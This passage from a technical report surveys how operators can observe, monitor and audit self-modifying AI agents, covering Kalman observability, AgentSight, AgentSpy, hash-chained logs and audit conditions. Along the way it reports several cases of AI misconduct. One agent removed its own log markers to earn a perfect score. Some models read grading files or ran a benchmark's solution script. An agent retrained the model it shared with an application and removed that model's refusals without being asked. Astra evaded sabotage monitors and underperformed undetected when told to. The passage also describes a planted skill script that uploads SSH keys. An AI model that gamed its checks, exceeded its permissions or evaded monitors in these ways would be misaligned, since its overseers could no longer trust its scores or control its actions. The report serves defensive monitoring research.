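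Only the tests designed for this flaw helped, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction entirely. SICA kept a milder version, and the altered Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a new, safe tool but left the old one in place. An operator who doesn't know the flaw would struggle to design such tests. If the operator has kept earlier versions of the agent and knows when the poisoned tests arrived, going back to a version from before then would be safer.

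Thompson's compiler actively copied its additions into each new version, whereas a harmful line in these agents survived simply because nothing rewarded its removal. Wheeler points out that Thompson's attack can fail when a change to the source code prevents the compiler from recognizing its target. An instruction in ordinary language is less fragile because a model can apply it to tasks its author never considered.

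### Reviewers that shared the goal

SICA already had a safeguard in which three model-based reviewers, each with different instructions, examine every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three always endorsed skipping the certificate check and objected only to the proposal's complexity and testing. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposed changes recognized the instruction to skip the check as bad security practice and suggested limiting it. The reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction survived because it helped programs pass the tests.

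Roesner and Kohno then added a security reviewer to a run with Qwen3.5-397B and told it to veto any proposal that raised security concerns. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that it was for a test environment and that programs would otherwise fail. Half of the neutral programs were then insecure. In the next generation, the reviewer insisted on trying a verified connection first, and all the neutral programs were safe. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that a reviewer can give way to the same pressure as the agent it reviews. Roesner and Kohno propose a veto that the software enforces regardless of test scores.

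### An agent that retrained its own model

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a case on 16 September 2026 that involved no attacker. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used one copy of an open model to power a coding agent and another to power an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same saved weights.

The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented, so it initially answered none of the test queries correctly. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries, but did not mention any kind of training. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model.

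The agent identified the model it shared with the application as the cause, fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples), and deployed the new weights. This repaired the application but also replaced the model that would power the agent's own later runs. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

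Fine-tuning was sensible for a model that had never seen kelp, but it also risked exposing the training data. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen family and reports that Irregular planted six invented values in the training data. The new model could reproduce three of them (a fake access key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original data. Anyone who used a service powered by that model might have been able to extract them.

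Irregular also trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. TechRadar reports that the agent wrote a program that contained the competitors' names and used a loop to generate training examples. The model would not have given such answers directly, but it could write code that produced them. Training on the examples removed the refusal from every service and agent that used the same weights. A record of the agent's actions could show that it ran a script and started a training job, both normal engineering work.

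Irregular sees this as a problem of authority. An operator may have good reasons to let an agent both train models and put software into service, without ever having decided that the agent may replace the model that powers it. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether the task includes changing the model and on who evaluates and approves the result. Fan and colleagues, whose model edited its own weights on instruction, also want a person to approve every model that a model produces, according to The Rio Times.

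The Rio Times also describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the model's score on a set of 500 math problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A tiny edit can evidently have a large effect, and a reviewer can't tell from the changed numbers what else is different, so approval has to rely on tests of behavior. Operators can at least limit how far a bad update spreads by giving the coding agent and the application separate copies of the weights and preventing the agent from writing to its own copy. A repair to the application then leaves the agent unchanged.

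## What an observer can see of an agent's actions

An operator who wants to know what an agent did yesterday has to work from records, and every record leaves something out. The ordering agent's trajectory, for example, doesn't show that a price is old. Control engineers had this problem with machines whose inner workings they could not measure directly, and in the 1960s they defined observability exactly.

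### When measurements reveal the state

Kalman introduced the definition of observability in 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. A system's state is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behavior. Its outputs are the quantities someone can measure directly. The system is completely observable if measuring the outputs for a limited time is enough to work out the whole state.

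Suppose that the wholesaler's warehouse holds s cases of olive oil, sells d cases every day and receives no deliveries. From one evening to the next,

s(k + 1) = s(k) − d(k)
d(k + 1) = d(k)

In matrix form, x(k + 1) = Fx(k) and y(k) = Hx(k). Here x is the pair (s, d), F has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), y is the measurement, and H picks out the quantity that someone measures. Kalman's test places the row H above the row HF. The system is observable if this small matrix has rank 2, which means that neither row is a multiple of the other. (With n variables, the rows run from H to HFⁿ⁻¹ and the rank must be n.)

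| Measurement | H | HF | Rank | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stock | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | Readings of 100 and 90 reveal both the stock and the daily sales |
| The daily sales | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Readings of 10, 10 and 10 fit a stock of 100 or of 500 |

More readings of the daily sales would not help, because each one gives the same information as the first. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes an electrical circuit with the same defect, in which an observer can work out the difference between two quantities from the current, but not their sum. Gilbert (1963) wrote that a system that is not observable has modes of behavior that cannot be detected from its outputs.

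The rank test applies to linear equations, so nobody can calculate a rank for a coding agent. But Kalman pointed out that Edward Moore had reached a matching result for machines that move between a finite number of states, which is closer to how programs work. The same idea also applies to agents. If two behaviors would leave identical records, nobody can tell from the records which one occurred, so the operator has to collect a different record to find out.

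### When the agent can change the sensors

In Kalman's equations, F describes how the system behaves and H describes the sensors. Both may change over time, but the calculation requires knowing how they change. An agent that can edit its own harness can alter its behavior and its log together without the observer knowing about either change.

For example, the report agent might find its log cluttered with download errors and edit the harness to record only successful downloads. A log without errors could then mean that every website worked or that the harness no longer records failures. Even if the edit was a sensible attempt to save space, it would make the log useless for finding stale prices. An operator therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot edit, and the dates of any changes to the code that writes its other records.

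### Four records of the same run

| Record | What produces it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model | Plans, doubts and reasons that the model writes down | Whatever the model leaves out |
| Trajectory | The harness | Each action the model requested and the result it received | What a program did within one action |
| Harness trace | Monitoring code in the harness and connected services | The order, length and outcome of model calls and tool calls | Programs that contain no monitoring code |
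| System-level record | The operating system and a network monitor | Programs started, files opened and hosts contacted | Purpose, computation inside a program, and work on other machines |

Harness traces often follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request passes through software. A trace consists of timed entries, such as one for a call to the model and another for the tool call that followed. Conventions for generative AI set common names for fields such as the model's name and the number of words or word fragments it processed. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group whose standards were beginning to unify the traces of commercial products such as Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog.

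A common format makes traces easier to compare but not more complete. When the ordering agent runs fetch_prices.py, the trace can show when the command started, how long it took and whether it failed. Unless the program itself reports which websites it contacts, the trace won't show them, and the report agent had no reason to write code that reports them.

Traces can also confuse what influenced a decision with what supports it, two relations that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an order without being a good reason for it. Two different runs can end with the same supporting evidence, so a list of sources for a conclusion does not show how the agent reached it.

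### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call the chain of thought. A person or another model can read it for signs of misbehavior. It is the only one of the four records in which the agent may directly state a purpose, such as getting around a restriction.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, lower monitorability means that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial."

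OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. When pushed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

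In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behavior. This difference is harder to interpret because monitorability also fell. If the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. The same problem arises with an agent that edits its own log, since its behavior and the record used to judge it can change at the same time.

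OpenAI still monitors full trajectories, including the chain of thought, in its internal work, and it has added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external uses of Astra that involve tools. It treats alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

An explicit plan to deceive someone in an agent's reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that there is no problem. Suppose that one run in 100 involves misbehavior and that a monitor reading the reasoning never raises a false alarm. If the reasoning reveals the misbehavior in 80% of those runs, finding nothing lowers the chance of misbehavior from 1% to about 0.2%. If it reveals only 20%, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.8%, so the operator learns very little.

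Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Some providers already encrypt the reasoning they return, as Bühler and colleagues note, so the customer can see an agent's actions but not its reasoning.

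### Linking messages to system events

A system-level record of an agent's actions doesn't depend on the model's own account of them. To open a file or contact another computer, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor that records system calls can capture the requests of every program an agent starts, including newly created ones.

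The difficulty is that system calls come without explanations. To a monitor that sees only system calls, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to connect the calls with the messages that led to them. It uses eBPF, a technology that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel, and it works in four steps:

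1. Monitoring programs attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's internet traffic, and copy the prompts and the model's answers in readable form.
2. Other monitoring programs record events in the kernel, such as a program starting or a file opening. They keep only events from the agent and the programs descended from it.
3. AgentSight links the two streams. It looks at which program started which, at whether an event closely followed an answer (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and at whether the same filename, command or web address appears in both.
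4. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether something went wrong.

In one test, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's introductory file directed it to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent then read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. In another test, the second model detected an agent repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. AgentSight also monitored six coding agents working together and showed that they sometimes delayed one another by locking shared files.

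Across three programming jobs, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 0.4% to 4.9%. The evidence that it detects problems is limited to three case studies, with no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. Its links between messages and actions are also partly guesswork. If an agent writes a script that the computer's scheduler runs hours later, there is no recent message to match, and the script may not count as a descendant of the agent. The second model can also make mistakes, and hostile text in the record could mislead it.

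### Recording whole runs with AgentSpy

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues presented in October 2026, replaces the second model with fixed rules. Each run takes place in its own small virtual machine (a simulated computer with a full operating system), which always starts from the same state. AgentSpy starts recording after the machine is ready and stops before it collects the results, so it doesn't record its own activity as the agent's. It logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and of every program the agent starts. It skips very frequent calls that don't refer to a file, program or host, such as those that manage memory.

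AgentSpy then summarizes the run as a star graph. Lines connect the center, which represents the whole run, to each command the agent ran, each file it read or wrote, and each host it contacted. The number on each line shows how many times that action occurred. Graphs of different runs are easy to compare because file and host names stay the same, whereas the operating system assigns new process numbers in every run. The graph leaves out the order of events and which program was responsible for each, so two runs that did the same things in a different order have the same graph. An analyst would need the underlying log to tell them apart.

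In the first section's example, where an agent searched a bibliography for fabricated entries, the graph adds information to the trajectory. In one step, the agent ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles, and the graph shows that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications. In another step, the agent ran a script that was supposed to search Google Scholar. The trajectory records the command and an error message, and the graph confirms that the script never contacted any host.

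**Comparing two runs.** For each type of resource T, AgentSpy divides every count by the total for that type. If p_a(r) is the share of resource r in run a, the similarity of runs a and b is

sim_T(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

where both sums cover every resource of that type that appears in either run. The result is 1 if the runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they had none in common. These are the connections to hosts in two runs of the bibliography task with the model GLM-5.3 Flash:

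| Host | Connections, run 1 | Connections, run 2 | Share, run 1 | Share, run 2 | Smaller share | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 125 | 0.829 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.829 |
| OpenAlex | 15 | 30 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.171 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| Total | 175 | 175 | 1 | 1 | 0.886 | 1.114 |

The similarity for hosts is 0.886 / 1.114, or 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.67 for commands and 0.69 for files, and the average of the three, 0.72, is the overall similarity of the two runs. The commands in a third run were much less similar to those in the first two, at 0.36, because the agent also tried general web searches. All three runs passed the task's nine tests, so the test results would not have shown this difference.

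To test the similarity measure, Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks from SkillsBench three times each with Codex and three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash). They compared each set of three runs of one task with mixed sets, in which one or two of the runs came from another task. Runs in the same-task sets were more similar to one another in 92.2% of comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Terra, average similarity was 0.60 for same-task sets and 0.30 for mixed sets.

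This test was fairly easy because the second task was always the one whose written guidance differed most from the first. It does not show that the measure can detect a small but important change within a task. Suppose a run makes the same 175 connections as an earlier one, plus a single connection to an attacker's server. The similarity for hosts is then 175/177, or about 0.99. A high similarity is little evidence of safety, so AgentSpy uses separate rules to assess that.

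### Runs that passed their tests

Bühler and colleagues also looked for behavior hidden by successful results. They examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports and labeled each combination independently, and they disagreed on only two.

| Behavior in at least one of the three runs | Combinations | Share of 88 |
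|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
| Reading the files used for grading (part of the row above) | 6 | 7% |
| Reaching the result without some or all of the guidance provided | 15 | 17% |

One run out of three was enough to count, so the share of individual runs could be lower. The labels also cover conduct that varies widely in seriousness. The most common unrelated activity was contacting a website the task did not call for. This included a web search about the suspicious bibliography entries, a step many people would consider reasonable. Ignoring guidance may also be harmless if the agent knows a better method.

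In the bibliography task, though, the guidance mattered. The agent was meant to check each publication's identifier, which is unique, but in one run it searched only by title. It found no good match for three publications, thought their identifiers looked odd, and declared them fabricated. The answer was correct, but by the same reasoning the agent could declare a genuine publication fabricated if the database lacked it.

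The runs in which agents read the grading files are more worrying, because passing the tests is then weak evidence of ability. All six combinations involved DeepSeek V4 Flash, and in two of them the model ran the benchmark's own solution script. In a self-modifying system that keeps whichever version scores best, such behavior could become permanent. A system-level record would let the operator disqualify those runs before their scores influence the next version.

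### One logged command and a stolen key

The clearest case for system-level records is an attack that Bühler and colleagues constructed. They added one instruction to the citation-checking skill, telling the agent to refresh its data by running a script called sync_cache.sh. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then runs the normal citation check.

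The trajectory would contain a single command that ran sync_cache.sh and finished without an error. The system-level record shows a program opening the private key file id_rsa and then connecting to drop.example.net. AgentSpy raises two alerts, one for reading a private key and one for contacting a host that the task's list does not allow. An agent that ran the script without reading it would not know about the upload either, so even honest written reasoning would not mention it.

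AgentSpy's rules cover four kinds of action: reading passwords and keys, changing or deleting files outside the agent's folder, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on an approved list. Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks from the Skill-Inject benchmark, each of a different type. Using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it.

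| | Runs | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out the attack | 18 | 14 |
| The agent received the instruction but did not carry out the attack | 7 | 0 |
| The skill did not contain the instruction | 25 | 0 |

AgentSpy caught every completed attack of four types: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting a service and installing malware. It missed four attacks, all of the fifth type, a backdoor. The script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of code, so that the agent might later send its work there. No rule applied, because the settings file was in the agent's own folder and the agent sent nothing during the run. An operator could add a rule against new Git addresses, but only after thinking of this danger.

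None of the 50 runs produced a false alarm, though only 32 could have. Even if those 32 were independent and typical of ordinary work, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 9%. The recording tools caused no measurable slowdown, but the runs varied so much in length that the experiment could have detected only a large one.

AgentSpy lets an attack finish inside the virtual machine so that an operator can examine all of it before deciding whether to use a skill. It complements a sandbox, which blocks forbidden actions during real work. If an agent later rewrites the skill's scripts, the operator must repeat the audit.

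### Why a monitor can stop an agent but not make it finish

Bühler and colleagues separate prohibitions, such as "never read a private key," from obligations, such as "follow the guidance." Earlier theory makes the same distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties.

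1. At any moment, the monitor has seen only the steps taken so far.
2. To enforce a rule, it must stop every run that breaks the rule and leave every acceptable run alone.
3. It may therefore stop a run only when no possible continuation could satisfy the rule.
4. Every violation must then become certain at some definite step, and this is what defines a safety property.

"Never contact a fourth website" meets the condition, because connecting to a fourth website breaks the rule whatever the agent does later, and the monitor can block that connection. "Publish the price report eventually" does not meet it, because the report agent might still publish in its next step, however long it has worked without doing so, and stopping it would guarantee failure.

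Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect that an agent has failed to publish a report by, say, seven o'clock, but stopping the agent then won't produce the report. Rules about order are more useful. An operator who wants an agent to test its code can forbid it to submit untested code, and the monitor can then block the submission. A monitor that can also act, for instance by running the tests itself, could enforce more than Schneider's result allows for monitors that can only stop the agent.

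This result is also why AgentSpy reports the two kinds of rule differently. It can raise an alert about a prohibition after a single system call. For an obligation, it has to wait for the run to end, and then it calculates a score, such as the share of a skill's files that the agent used. In the three bibliography runs with GLM-5.3 Flash, the agent used one, one and two of the skill's 14 files. A person still has to decide whether that was too few.

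### What system-level records miss

A system-level record would have helped explain the stale price. It would have shown fetch_prices.py trying to reach the supplier on the morning the website failed, then opening a file of saved prices. An earlier entry would have shown the report agent changing fetch_prices.py. The wholesaler could have connected the two events through the script's name and worked out much of what the ordering agent's trajectory left out.

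The record would not show why the report agent made the change. System calls rarely reveal an agent's purpose. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had already retrieved the correct data onto its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission. It did so only because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A list of its connections would look much the same if it had wanted to leak the data. The two researchers who read AgentSpy's reports had a similar problem and consulted the trajectory whenever an agent's intent was unclear.

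Computation inside a program is also invisible to AgentSpy, because a program needs a system call to open a file but not to multiply two numbers. A version of fetch_prices.py that raised every price by 1% would contact the same websites and open the same files as a version that left prices unchanged. AgentSpy's records of the two could be identical, because it logs that a program opened a file for writing but not what the program wrote.

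A computer's kernel can record only what happens on that computer. If an agent sends a program to run on a cloud service, the local record contains the connection and perhaps the amount of data sent. The files the program opened and the hosts it contacted are in the cloud provider's records, if it keeps any. The same gap exists for outside tools that agents use over the internet, and usually for the model, which runs on its developer's machines.

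All of this assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the recording. Bühler and colleagues trust the operating system that hosts the virtual machine and treat the agent software as honest. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that records it could switch off the monitor or edit the log afterwards, so the operator needs a way to detect missing or altered entries.

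## Records that an agent cannot quietly change

In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edited the code that writes its log. The edit gave the agent a perfect score without fixing the fault the score was meant to measure.

### The removed log markers

When its prompt grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented tool use, writing out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling any tool. In one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the model reported that six tests had passed, but it had not run them.

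The researchers gave the system 150 rounds to solve the problem and scored every new agent on three programming tasks. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. A separate checker searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitations and, if it did, a second for using real tools throughout, so the highest possible average was 2.0.

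Agent 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Against its instructions, its last edit replaced the markers with a structured entry containing each tool's name, input and result. The checker then had no markers to find, but the model still invented tool calls. Agent 96, with the second-highest score, 1.67, reduced the problem without tampering with the markers.

Agent 114 had a perfect score, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen it. Because the archive stored each agent's parent and code changes, Zhang and colleagues could trace that score to the edit that removed the markers. Someone still has to read the lineage to find such an edit, and they don't explain what first made them suspicious.

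The agent may not have intended to cheat. The comments in its code describe the edit as a format change, and a well-meant cleanup would have earned the same score.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checker from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the checker. But they left the markers in a file that the agents could edit. A safer design would use a separate program, which no agent can change, to carry out and record the tool calls. The checker could then compare that record with the calls in the model's text.

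### What a later audit requires

Observability is how well a system's signals show what happened inside it. Monitoring means watching those signals, usually during a run, to raise an alert or stop the agent. Auditability is how well an outsider can later establish which component did what, and under what permission.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that an audit needs. To apply them to the price report, suppose the wholesaler discovers the order that was based on an old price and asks its accountant to investigate. The accountant receives only the ordering agent's trajectory, which the harness stores as an ordinary file.

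| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | Result for the price report |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Partly met: the command and table are there, but not the saved file that the program read |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs | Not met: nothing shows that the program fell back on an old price |
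| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | Not met for a rule about the age of prices, because the table has no dates |
| Responsibility attribution | The whole chain of components behind the action | Not met: the chain ends at the ordering agent and omits the report agent's edit |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has changed the record | Not met: anyone who can write to the file can alter it unnoticed |

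The third condition allows three outcomes. If the wholesaler forbids orders based on prices more than a day old, an order may comply with the rule or violate it, or the record may not be enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if none of the relevant entries contains a field that the rule requires. If the log omits the date of each price, the accountant needs that date added, because logging more orders without it would not help.

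This framework covers only rules that a computer can check from recorded fields. It would not settle whether an email revealed information that could identify a customer. Each operator must also decide how complete a record has to be, and Nian and colleagues offer no tested thresholds.

Nian and colleagues argue that thorough recording is practical, and cite Aegis, a program that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only the immediate caller, not the full chain of agents behind a request. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis and the other tools they cite, and they have not yet fully audited a single system under all five conditions.

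Evidence of authorship can survive even when the logs are lost. One method slightly alters the statistical pattern of each agent's word choices, so that an auditor with the right keys can later work out which agent wrote each part of a shared text. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of words and word fragments. The operator has to set this up in advance, and it can't show whether an action complied with a rule or whether someone altered a log.

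### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each record r gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose that a log of the price report contains three records, and that someone later changes the second to read "reaches every supplier." The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters:

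| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday: the report agent replaces version 7c1e of fetch_prices.py with b940 | 52af | 52af |
| 2 | Thursday, 06:00: fetch_prices.py cannot reach a supplier and reads a saved price | e813 | 0c6d |
| 3 | Thursday, 06:05: the ordering agent drafts an order | 9b70 | f41e |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 0c6d, which does not match the stored e813. If the culprit also replaces e813 with 0c6d, the third hash no longer matches. The culprit would have to replace every later hash too, and the log would then end in f41e instead of 9b70. Anyone who had kept a copy of the original final hash would notice.

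A matching final hash therefore shows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since that hash was calculated. It does not show that the log is complete or true:

- **Events never recorded.** If the harness had not logged the failed connection, records 1 and 3 would form a valid chain on their own.
- **A missing end.** If someone deletes record 3, the remaining chain is valid and ends in e813. Only a person who knew about 9b70 could tell that something was missing.
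- **False entries.** If the harness had written "reaches every supplier" in the first place, the chain would protect that statement as well as it protects a true one.

Someone who controls the whole log can also write a new chain from the beginning. The remedy is to anchor the log by regularly storing its latest hash where neither the agent nor the log's owner can alter it. The wholesaler could email the hash to its accountant every evening. The accountant would not need to see the records, but could later check that the log still led to the same hash. Anchoring protects only the records made before the latest hash was stored, so an agent could still delete records from the past few hours.

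*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can anchor its log on a public ledger. The system combines the hashes of many records in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole batch. This structure, called a Merkle tree, means the ledger has to hold only one short value per batch. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered records. It added about 48 microseconds per event.

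Nian and colleagues rank signed records above unsigned chains because outsiders can verify signed records independently, provided the agent cannot access the signing key.

Missing events require a different check. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may help an auditor distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. An operator can also compare the harness's log with a system-level record. If the system-level record shows that a program started but the harness's log has no matching entry, one of the two is incomplete.

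### Recording what moves between stores

A protected log is useful only if it contains the right events. Most logs concentrate on tool calls, but the report agent's behavior changed because the harness loaded a new line from its instruction file. Shah and Kathrotia's design, published in November 2026, records movements of this kind. It divides an agent's state into four stores: the working context (the prompt and the model server's cache of text it has processed), the history of the current session, the persistent memory, and the outside environment. The harness writes a hash-chained record at each of eight transfers between stores or agents:

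| Transfer | What happens | Main fields recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page enters the prompt | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories | Hash of each item, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | The harness shortens the conversation | Names and user constraints kept or dropped, and a link to the full text |
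| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | Writer, sources, labels and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | Sources, authority label, and entries replaced or withdrawn |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, approval, how often the approval has been used, and the time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, history, memory and cache, and effects already committed |
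| Delegation | An agent passes work to another | Task, labels, permissions passed on, and the result returned |

For the price report, Tuesday's context-assembly record would have contained a new hash for the instruction file, pointing the accountant toward the new rule.

Rollback can also fail because of what remains in a server's cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite work by Zhang and Yang in which a harness abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the prompt, but the cache still held traces of it. Those traces changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and a log of prompts and tool calls would not show why.

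To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built 120 normal runs and 120 with a planted fault, such as a forged source, a dropped constraint or a reused approval. They compared it with a log of tool calls and with traces in the standard OpenTelemetry format:

| Record | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
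| Log of tool calls | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that link content to its sources reduced the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. The fixed checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, much less than screenshots or full copies of the text would need.

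The detection rates probably make the design look better than it is, because Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in the same transfers that their records cover, while the other two logs lacked many of the fields needed to find those faults. They acknowledge that the design needs broader testing with live models in real operations, and that no common benchmark yet covers a chain of faults from a hidden command through memory to an incomplete rollback.

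The design also assumes that an attacker cannot modify the harness. That assumption fails for an agent that edits its own harness, unless the recorder runs as a separate program beyond the agent's permissions. The design also doesn't replace a system-level record, because it records only the command and arguments used to run a generated program.

Detailed records can hold personal data, which conflicts with privacy rules that limit what a company may keep. Shah and Kathrotia propose storing sensitive text separately, under access controls or encryption, with only its hash in the chain. The operator can then delete the text without breaking the chain, but an auditor can no longer read the deleted text.

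### Linking a line of code to the failure behind it

Knowing that the report agent changed fetch_prices.py on Tuesday doesn't tell the accountant why it added the fallback. Version-control software such as Git can show when each line last changed, but usually not which failure led to the change. Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, describe a coding agent that stores this link automatically:

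1. A model writes a program, and a model also writes tests for it.
2. When a test fails, the model receives the error and returns an explanation and a revised program.
3. The system compares the two versions and identifies each changed snippet of code.
4. For each changed snippet, a database stores the failed test, the error, the round number and the model's explanation. It keeps the old snippet too, marked as disabled.

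Each snippet also has a permanent key that fixes its place in the file, so adding a line does not disturb the histories of the lines around it. In one illustrative example, a program that printed Fibonacci numbers lacked a check for negative input. After a test with −1 failed, the model added the check, and anyone who later looked up that line's history would find the failed test.

Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small, single-file tasks with one model writing the code and another writing the tests. On average, 30% of a program's snippets could be traced to a recorded failure. Ten of the tasks still had failing tests after six rounds of repair. Some of the generated tests were wrong, so even a complete and accurate history can link a line of code to a mistaken test.

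The stored error comes directly from the test run, but the explanation is the model's own account and may be false. Rong He gave a small model a faulty rule telling it to write counts in words, then asked it to diagnose its failures. The model mentioned the rule in seven of 12 diagnoses. In six of those, it wrongly claimed that it had not followed the rule, when it had, for example, answered "five" instead of "5."

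### Whether the recorded failure explains the change

Even an accurate history may show only what came before an edit. He's October 2026 reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, described earlier, found no sign that the edits were aimed at the failures that had prompted them. The edits repaired those failures 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the same agents' other failures, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 10 percentage points, but it can't detect an edit that helps with every failure equally.

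The system's design helps explain the result, because the agent that writes the code sees only a general proposal, not the failure that led to it. Early in one run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The lineage would list a different failure for each attempt, although any of the three could have led to the same change.

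He did find a clear effect in a more direct setup, where small models revised their own instructions after seeing a failed question and its correct answer. Qwen3-4B repaired a question 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. A lineage can therefore explain some changes, but an operator has to test whether it does. He recommends choosing the failure at random and recording whether each edit repaired that failure, how many others it repaired, and which correct answers it broke.

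### Working back from a claim

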